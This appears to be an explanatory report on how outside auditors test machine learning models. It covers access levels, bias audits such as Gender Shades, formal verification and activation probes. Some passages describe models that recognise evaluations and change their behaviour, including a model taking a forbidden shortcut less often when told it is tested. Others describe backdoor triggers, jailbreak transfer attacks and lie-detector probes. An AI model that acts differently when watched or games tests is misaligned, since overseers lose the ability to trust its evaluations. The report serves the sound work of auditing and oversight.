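# White-box and third-party testing of machine learning systems: how outsiders can verify a model's decisions

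## What does it mean to verify a decision made by a learned model?

In third-party testing of machine learning systems, people outside an organisation check the models that it builds or uses. Banks use such models to score loan applications, employers use them to rank job candidates, and welfare agencies use them to flag claims for investigation. Technology companies build much larger models on the same basic principles to write text and carry out tasks on a computer. A model's developer builds it and its deployer makes decisions with it, though often one organisation does both. An auditor is a person or body outside both that tests the system or checks its owner's claims about it. Some auditors can only send a model inputs and read the outputs. In white-box testing, the auditor can also examine the numbers inside the model.

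### A lender and a refused applicant

A learned model is a mathematical function whose details come from data rather than from a programmer. Suppose a lender has records of past loans that list each borrower's income, debts and years in work, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender's engineers choose a general form for the function, with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights, and give the weights arbitrary starting values. For each past borrower, a training program computes the model's prediction, compares it with what happened, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. When further passes through the records stop improving the predictions, the engineers hold the weights fixed and use the model on new applicants.

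To score a new applicant, the model multiplies her details by the first layer of weights, adds up the results, and passes them through further layers of the same kind. The intermediate values are called activations. The final output is a single number z, called the logit, which the model converts into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The lender reads the score as the estimated chance that the applicant will repay, and approves everyone at or above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, the lender refuses an applicant whose logit is 0.28, because her score is 0.57. It would have approved her at a threshold of 0.55 with the same weights, so the refusal depends on the threshold the lender's managers chose as well as on the model.

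If a programmer wrote a lending rule by hand, someone reading the code might find a line that rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. A learned model's code has no such line. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article on automated decisions, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out that the code reveals only the learning method, while the decision rule comes from the data. Two lenders could run identical programs on different loan records and refuse different people.

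Twitter published its recommendation code in March 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found that outsiders could not use the code to explain why a given post reached a given user. Twitter had withheld the trained models and the data because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. The formula that weights likes against replies was also missing from the code, and Twitter had to publish it separately.

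The company, now called X, has since handed more of the ranking to a learned model. X (2026) states in its May 2026 release notes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. According to *xAI*, a newsletter analysis by Bessi (2026), the code released four months earlier came without any weights. The May release includes a small trained model, which X labels "mini". Anyone can now run it, but its rankings may not match those of the live feed's model.

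### Identity, property and process

The refused applicant, or a regulator acting for her, could ask the lender to back up different claims. One is a claim of identity, that this model, given her details, produced this output. Formally, it says that f_w(x) = 0.57, where f is the function, w is the set of weights the lender applies to everybody, and x is what she actually wrote on the form. The claim is false if an employee mistyped her income, a server still running last year's model scored her application, or a manager overrode the score. Kroll and colleagues note that even when the rule is published, people can still wonder whether it really produced the decision in their own case.

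A property claim concerns the model's behaviour over many applicants: that it is accurate, fair or safe to a stated degree. The claim needs an exact definition before anyone can check it. Take the demographic parity gap, a common measure of unequal treatment. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define it as the difference between two groups' average predictions:

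gap = | average of f(x) in group 1 − average of f(x) in group 0 |

Other users of the term compare approval rates, which can give a different result. Suppose every applicant in one group scores 0.61, while half of the other group scores 0.90 and half scores 0.32. Both groups average 0.61, so the gap in average predictions is zero. But the lender's threshold is 0.60, so it approves all of the first group and only half of the second, a gap of 50 percentage points in approval rates. The lender could still truthfully advertise a gap of zero by using the definition based on average predictions.

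A process claim is about how people built and used the model. The lender might claim that its training records covered the years 2018 to 2024, that the engineers left out race and sex, that someone tested the model before launch, or that a loan officer reviews every refusal close to the threshold. The evidence for such claims is in files and in what staff remember, and very little of it is in the function f.

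Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unsupported. Suppose the lender proves that its standard model gave the applicant 0.57, perhaps with one of the cryptographic proofs designed for this purpose. The model could still be inaccurate or discriminatory. Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for decisions that follow an announced set of rules, applied consistently, and they say explicitly that regularity does not make the rules good policy.

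A favourable property result is no better as evidence about her own case. An auditor might measure a gap of 0.02 across 10,000 test applications and learn nothing about whether the same model scored her. The measurement also relies on an identity claim for each of the 10,000 answers, namely that the model under audit produced it from that application. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers to study how an auditor might catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who fails to catch this will compute the gap correctly, but from false answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, had argued that evidence from queries, unlike evidence from other forms of access, can be definitively attributed to the system under audit. That holds if the auditor knows that the answers come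 from the system in use, which a test interface run by the developer does not establish.

A sound process does not guarantee that a model has the desired property. The lender's engineers may have honestly left race out of the data, but a postcode can stand in for it and reproduce a gap. A good test result also does not prove that the model works as it should or that its owner prepared it properly. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. They add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw.

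Findings of any kind also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models, warns that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. If the lender retrains its model in March, an audit from February describes a model the lender no longer uses.

### What the lender would hand over

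An auditor's access determines how many of these claims they can check. This report uses the terms of Casper and colleagues, who took black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing and added a category, outside-the-box, for what surrounds the model.

| Access | What the lender hands over | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A way to submit applications and see the answers, and nothing else | Submit real or invented applications; change one detail at a time and see when the decision flips |
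| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal values, such as the score of 0.57, the logit or selected activations | See how close each applicant came to the threshold |
| White-box | Full access to the weights, architecture, activations and gradients (how far the output would move if an input or a weight changed slightly) | Search systematically for failures, trace how the model arrives at a score, train it further to bring out hidden behaviour |
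| Outside-the-box | Training records, code, design documents, decision logs, internal test results, time with staff | Look for errors and gaps in the data; compare the lender's account of its process with the files |

An auditor with grey-box access, who sees a model's scores, learns more from each case than one with black-box access, who sees only its decisions, because applicants with scores of 0.59 and 0.05 receive the same refusal. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) measures the difference for an auditor who keeps drawing cases until the evidence on the gap between groups is strong enough to stop. For one test model, the auditor needed an average of 191 cases when seeing only decisions, 94 when seeing scores and 77 when seeing logits. The saving varied with how far the true gap was from the permitted limit.

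A developer can give an auditor white-box access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights. A lender that treats its model as a trade secret would presumably prefer this to sending the auditor a copy.

Outside-the-box access complements the other kinds of access in the table rather than including them. In Casper and colleagues' chart of techniques, it does not on its own permit even a simple test set, since an auditor can't submit a test application to a collection of documents. The chart also shows that white-box access alone does not permit an evaluation of the training data, because a model's weights don't include a list of the loans it was trained on. An auditor who wants to check both a property claim and a process claim will usually need some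 white-box and some outside-the-box access.

Other authors define these levels of access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, counts the training data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access. It uses "grey-box" only for the access of a company that deploys somebody else's model and so has the logs and the instructions given to the model, but not the weights. The glossary in Brundage and colleagues also places training data under white-box access. Readers therefore learn little from the term "white-box access" in an audit report unless the report lists what the access included. That list can be long, since the inventory in Brundage and colleagues runs from query interfaces and saved training checkpoints to board minutes and casual conversations with employees.

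Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor should get. Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum for any meaningful audit. They argue that, among other advantages, it lets auditors use the same test on any kind of model and exposes no proprietary code or data. They accept that it is insufficient in some contexts, and that it cannot show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. In practice, white-box access is mostly limited to the model's owner. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists it as available to first parties and possibly to second parties, and cites the cooperative audit of pymetrics, a maker of software for screening job candidates, as a case where outsiders had grey-box access.

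### Audits, evaluations and who carries them out

An evaluation measures a model's behaviour, while an audit checks the model, or a claim about it, against a standard. Testing the lender's model and finding a gap of 0.04 is an evaluation. An audit compares that gap with what the lender promised or what the law permits to determine whether it is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which provides assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards.

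Many people use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits that examined AI systems as integrated wholes, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied significantly. In more than two-thirds of the audits, several actors shared the evaluation, and most of those actors were neither external nor independent.

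A tester's relationship to the audited organisation affects what they can see and report. The lender's own risk team tests internally and has access to every file. A firm hired by the lender works under a contract that typically sets the scope of the job and how deeply the firm is involved. A journalist who submits matched pairs of applications acts without the lender's invitation and can choose the question freely, but usually has black-box access at best. A regulator also acts without an invitation, but may have legal powers to demand more access. Cen and Alur call the hired firm an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for auditors the audited organisation has not hired. Brundage and colleagues follow the broader, now common usage, in which a third-party audit is one done by any body independent of the developer and deployer, even if the audited company pays for it.

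An evaluator needs more than organisational separation from the developer to be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also requires that evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. They must also have the means to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time. The paper's opening example is a joint exercise in 2025 between national AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models. On this account, an institute can help with a test without having the power to decide what it covers or to repeat it.

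Outside auditors are needed for two main reasons. The lender's staff know the model best, but they work for a company that loses business for as long as the model waits for approval. Brundage and colleagues describe the same conflict at the leading AI companies, where safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. The public has no such conflict, but it has almost no access. The refused applicant has seen only her own input and the model's output. The lender can't simply publish everything, because its records contain other people's financial details, which the law may forbid it to disclose, as Kroll and colleagues observe. An auditor under a duty of confidentiality can examine these records on the public's behalf, if the owner or the law allows it. Owners are often reluctant, and Goyal and colleagues report that companies resist deeper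 access on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy. These concerns have some basis, because even an outsider limited to queries can sometimes reconstruct features of a model or extract pieces of its training data.

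## What can an auditor learn from inputs and outputs alone?

Most black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, follow one of two designs. In a sampling audit, the auditor runs many cases through the model and estimates a rate, such as the share of applicants it approves. In a matched-pair audit, the auditor submits the same case twice with one attribute changed, such as the applicant's name, and checks whether the decision changes. Both designs are cheap, and other people can repeat them. If the system is sold to the public, an auditor can use either design without the owner's consent, but may face legal risks.

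### Estimating a gap from a sample

Suppose the lender approves 62 per cent of applicants in one group and 54 per cent in another, a gap of 8 percentage points. The auditor doesn't know these figures and estimates them by running n randomly chosen applications from each group through the model. Chance makes the estimate differ from sample to sample. In about 95 per cent of samples, the estimated gap falls within a margin m of the true one, where

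m = 1.96 × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n )

Here p₁ and p₀ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors either side of the mean that takes in 95 per cent of a normal distribution. Solving for n gives the sample the auditor needs:

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / m²

For a margin of 3 points, n = 3.84 × (0.2356 + 0.2484) / 0.0009, or about 2,070 applicants per group. An auditor who measured a gap of 8 points would then report a range of 5 to 11 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of 1 point takes nine times as many applicants, about 18,600 per group.

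The formula is valid only if the auditor samples at random from the people the claim is about. If the test applications all come from young professionals, a larger sample only gives a more precise answer about young professionals. The gap may also have more than one explanation, since the two groups may differ in income and debts as well as in race or sex.

Auditors who pay for each query can save money by choosing their queries instead of drawing them at random. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that uses a small stand-in model to narrow the range of gaps consistent with the answers so far. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, had to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

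### Gender Shades

The best-known sampling audit of commercial AI products is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Customers used these programs through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on existing test collections.

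Testing on those collections would have hidden the problem anyway, because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin. So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. The researchers then ran the photographs through each program and counted the errors separately for four groups.

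| Share of faces misclassified, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have truthfully advertised an accuracy of nearly 94 per cent even though its program misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Differences in photo quality could have explained this, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African members alone, whose photographs were of comparable quality. In that subset, everyone Microsoft's program misclassified was a darker-skinned woman.

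The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names two months later. Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the programs again in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. IBM and Microsoft both said that training data was important, but outsiders could not see exactly what either company had changed.

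In its own test on a replica of the benchmark, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while the outside auditors measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the cases in which its program's confidence was at least 99 per cent.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5 per cent. The contrast with the companies named in the first audit suggests that publishing a company's name along with its error rates pushes it to act. This evidence is weak because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their progress since then is unknown. The named companies' new versions may also do better on the audit's photographs than on other faces.

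### Changing one detail at a time

Labour economists developed the matched-pair design to test employers. They sent out résumés that differed only in the name and counted the replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real job advertisements and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers showed the models one candidate at a time and told them to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview.

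Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer contribute nothing to the gap, so the auditor counts only those in which the answers differ. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

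χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

Pairing also makes a test more precise, because differences in income or experience between the two applicants no longer add noise to the result. When the gap is small, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(d/n), where d is the share of pairs with different answers and n is the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, d was 5.8 per cent. With the same d, an auditor could estimate the lender's gap to within about 1 point using 2,070 matched pairs, compared with 3 points using two separate samples of that size.

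However, the two designs answer different questions, so auditors using them may get different results and both be right. If the lender's model has no field for the applicant's name, changing the name won't change the decision. The model could still approve one group 8 percentage points less often than another because it relies on postcodes.

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in the study that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. An auditor therefore can't assume that a finding about one model applies to its successor, even from the same company. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names, but its later GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap.

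### How the question affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question changes whom a model favours. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five current models. They asked the models for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates.

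The researchers had planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance, and about two of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. After they corrected for this, none was significant. The order of the list influenced the rankings at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places on average, but the margins of error are too wide to say that order definitely mattered more than race.

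A result of "no difference" is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably tell planted gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. In hiring, extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the aid study (0.067 places), but they could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

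Vohra and Ravikiran's results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gao and colleagues measured a 1-point preference for Black names in it, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in hiring decisions across their five models together. The studies used different names, profiles and instructions, and pooling five models can hide a small effect in one. Names are also a weak signal of race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites earlier work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

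In both studies the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so neither tested a product that an employer or bank uses. Black-box testing can be used on such products, which is one of its main advantages. An auditor who queries the deployed system measures the behaviour that applicants meet, with the owner's instructions, filters and approval threshold in place. *Gender Shades* came closer to testing a deployed system, because it tested programs that the companies were selling.

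### Failures too rare to sample

Auditors often want to know whether a model ever does something unacceptable. If a failure occurs at random in a share p of cases, an auditor who tries n cases will see no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 random trials without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A lender's model that fails at half that rate, or 100 times in 200,000 applications a year, would show no failures in 3,000 trials about 22 per cent of the time.

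An auditor who runs 3,000 random trials has about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one input in a million (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3000). A 95 per cent chance would require roughly 3 million trials. Some faults of this kind are deliberate. A dishonest engineer could train the lender's model to approve anyone who asks to borrow exactly 7,431.19, a figure ordinary applicants would almost never type. Security researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box methods do not reliably detect, along with jailbreaks, inputs worded to get round a model's safeguards.

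Testing suspicious inputs may expose a fault much sooner than random sampling. But if the auditor finds no fault this way, the 3/n formula does not apply, because it requires a random sample.

The problem is worse for language models, since an input can be a whole conversation. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the AI company Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may miss behaviour that only appears as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a harmful request at first and comply after the user rephrases it several times. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

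### The cause of a decision

Black-box access also makes it hard to find out why a model produced a result. Suppose an auditor resubmits the refused applicant's form, changing one detail each time, and finds that either 2,000 more in income or two more years in her job would have got her the loan. The auditor still doesn't know which of her details lowered the score most, or whether the model treats her job history as a substitute for something else, such as her age.

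Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box techniques for producing such explanations fail to identify what causes the output. They also note that when an auditor asks a language model to justify a decision, the justification it writes tends not to match the process that produced the decision.

Systems with several parts are also harder to audit from outside. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that screens its answers, and an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which. The difference matters to anyone who might later use the model without the filter.

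*Gender Shades* had the same limit. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that the programs failed most often on darker-skinned women, but could not show that skin colour itself was the cause. They suggested that skin colour might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, which the companies had not described.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That is a safe assumption for the lender's scoring formula, which always gives the same score for the same numbers, as long as the lender has not connected the auditor to a different model. A language model may behave differently in a test, because the text it is given contains clues about where that text comes from. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness.

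*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The study showed each model records of both, 746 in total, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

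Models recognise some fairness tests more easily than others. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application four times under names that signalled different races. When later asked what the request had been for, the models said it was a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. They ranked all four candidates equal in every such case. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the equal rankings do not by themselves show that the models were concealing bias. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time.

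A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. An auditor can check for a difference with another matched pair, running the same task with and without a notice that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the notice and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The author calls the work tentative, and these figures cover only one task and one wording of the notice. The model may also have suspected a test in some runs without the notice, so 34 per cent is not necessarily the rate in real use.

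Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real cases from anonymised records of the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

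Success seemed to depend heavily on what a model thought the test was about. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task. The researchers say that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks. Still, an auditor can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model's real behaviour is worse than its measured behaviour.

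OpenAI could make this comparison because it has records of real use, which an outside auditor with only black-box access lacks. Anthropic used readings of its model's internal activity, which such an auditor also lacks. Its system card, the report it publishes with a new model, gives the share of test transcripts in which these readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

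## What can an auditor do with the model's weights and internal activity?

White-box access lets an auditor calculate many things that a black-box tester can only look for by trial and error. It also allows tests that can't be done with queries alone, such as altering the activations partway through a decision or training the model further. Some white-box methods produce proofs, but only for fairly small models. The methods that work on large language models give weaker evidence that is easy to misread.

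### Searching for failures with gradients

Suppose a simple lending model scores applicants on income (x₁) and years in work (x₂), which the lender has rescaled to comparable sizes. The score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, and the lender approves anyone who scores zero or above. An applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 scores 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so the lender refuses her.

An auditor might want to know the smallest change that would reverse this decision. The weights, (3, 4), give the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is the model's gradient. Each unit of movement in that direction adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the score, so the distance she needs to move is

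3 / √(3² + 4²) = 3/5 = 0.6

This takes her from (1, 1) to (1.36, 1.48), where the score is zero. The auditor can calculate this change from the weights without querying the model. A black-box tester who changes one detail at a time would have to raise x₁ by 1 or x₂ by 0.75, and would need several queries to find those figures.

In a network with several layers, the gradient varies from one input to another, so the auditor computes it at the applicant's own details, takes a small step, and repeats the process from the new point. If a step leaves the range of changes the auditor allows, the search moves back to the nearest allowed point. This method is called projected gradient descent. The calculation is much like the one used in training, except that the auditor changes the input and keeps the weights fixed.

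A tester who sees scores but not weights can estimate the gradient by nudging each input in turn. For the two-input model, this takes two extra queries. VGGNet-16, an image classifier, takes in 150,528 numbers per image, so one estimate would need that many extra queries. An auditor with the weights can compute the exact gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Text is harder to search this way because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Casper and colleagues describe several ways round this, including using gradients to pick out promising word substitutions. They also report that attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models from 2023, by running white-box searches on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor can also search for a harmful change to the activations,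 which are numbers even in a language model and so can be changed by small amounts. This can expose weaknesses that are hard to reach through the input, although no real input may produce the altered activations.

Anyone can confirm a failure found by a search by running that input, but a failure may still exist if the search finds nothing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks whose designers planted failures that gradient search has difficulty finding. Gradient search could also miss the backdoor from the previous section, which approves anyone who asks to borrow exactly 7,431.19. If the hidden part of the network is inactive at every other amount, the gradient at those amounts doesn't reveal it.

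### Proving that a small model has no failures

Formal verification can rule out failures. The auditor gives a program called a verifier the network, a region of possible inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy. The verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs are an applicant's income x₁ and debts x₂, both in tens of thousands, and it uses the common function ReLU(v), which equals v if v is positive and 0 otherwise:

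h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2)

z = h₁ − h₂ − 4

The lender approves if z is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 20,000 has x = (3, 2), which gives h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1 and z = −1, so the lender refuses him. He suspects someone mistyped his figures. The auditor wants to know whether an error of up to 1,000 in either figure could have changed the decision, so the region is x₁ from 2.9 to 3.1 and x₂ from 1.9 to 2.1.

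The auditor now works out the lowest and highest value each unit could take:

- h₁ is lowest with low income and high debts (5.8 − 2.1 = 3.7) and highest with the reverse (6.2 − 1.9 = 4.3).
- h₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
- z therefore lies between 3.7 − 1.1 − 4 = −1.4 and 4.3 − 0.9 − 4 = −0.6.

Every possible score is below zero, so no error of that size could have changed the refusal. The proof covers every combination of figures in the region, which no number of test queries could do.

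If the error could be as large as 3,000, the same steps put z between −2.2 and 0.2, and the proof fails even though the true maximum is −0.4. The upper limit is too high because it combines the highest h₁, which requires an income of 33,000, with the lowest h₂, which requires an income of 27,000, and the applicant can't have both incomes. The auditor can fix this by splitting the region at an income of 30,000 and repeating the calculation on each half. The upper limits are then −0.4 and −0.1, which completes the proof.

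The best verifiers use much the same method with tighter bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, the top programs in the 2026 competition bounded each unit with linear formulas instead of fixed numbers, which keeps track of inputs that several units share. They also split the problem into smaller parts wherever the bounds were too loose. Each run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. Given enough time, a verifier could find the 7,431.19 backdoor in a small lending model or prove that there is none.

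α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2025, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. However, most of the networks were small. Nearly a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and only 18 involved the largest network, VGGNet-16, which has 138 million. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the VGGNet-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. The competition total therefore doesn't show that verifiers can handle every reasonable question about a network of that size.

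Even on smaller networks, a model can get many more answers right than a verifier can prove. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to the pixels. One labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0 per cent that the label was correct and that no permitted change would alter it. For a similar classifier that had to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

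Language models are even harder to verify because their architecture, the transformer, multiplies pairs of activations that both depend on the input. A verifier has to enclose the curved surface of possible products between flat planes. If activations q and k both lie between 0 and 2, their product is at most 2q and also at most 2k, and each of these bounds is a valid upper plane. When q is 2 and k is 0, the product is 0, but the first plane allows anything up to 4. Errors like this build up over the layers and cause false alarms.

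Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combined the two planes to get tighter bounds and improved precision on most of their 1,400 test problems. But their ten models only classified the sentiment of short texts, and they say that verifying transformers is still at a very early stage. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, has about 500 times as many weights as VGGNet-16.

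Verification is realistic for a lender's scoring network with a few thousand weights, and it can cover more than typing errors. An auditor could try to prove that a higher income never lowers the score, or that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. Both properties compare two runs of the same network, which the competition's standard language for describing problems could not express until its 2026 version. A proof of the second property would cover every matched pair in the region, not just the pairs an auditor submits in a matched-pair audit.

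Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed program and one from the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed model rounds its numbers, so a score very close to the threshold may fall on the other side in practice. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that other programs can check.

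### Reading activations with a probe

On a large language model, an auditor can't prove much about the output, but can look for signs of a particular property in the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that takes the activations as input. For each fragment of text it processes, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers at every layer. If a is that list at one chosen point, a typical probe estimates the chance that the property is present as

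p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v·a + c)))

This is the lender's formula for turning a logit into a score, with activations in place of the applicant's details. The auditor finds the weights v and the constant c from labelled examples, such as replies known to be true and replies known to be false. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

A probe that detects lies would be useful to an auditor who can't check every statement a model makes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such probes from earlier research. One probe was trained on a single question with two opposite answers, and another on 129,776 responses.

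In one experiment, three language models gave false answers when told to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and true answers to the same questions in their ordinary role as a helpful assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUROC scores between 0.86 and 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones came after instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions.

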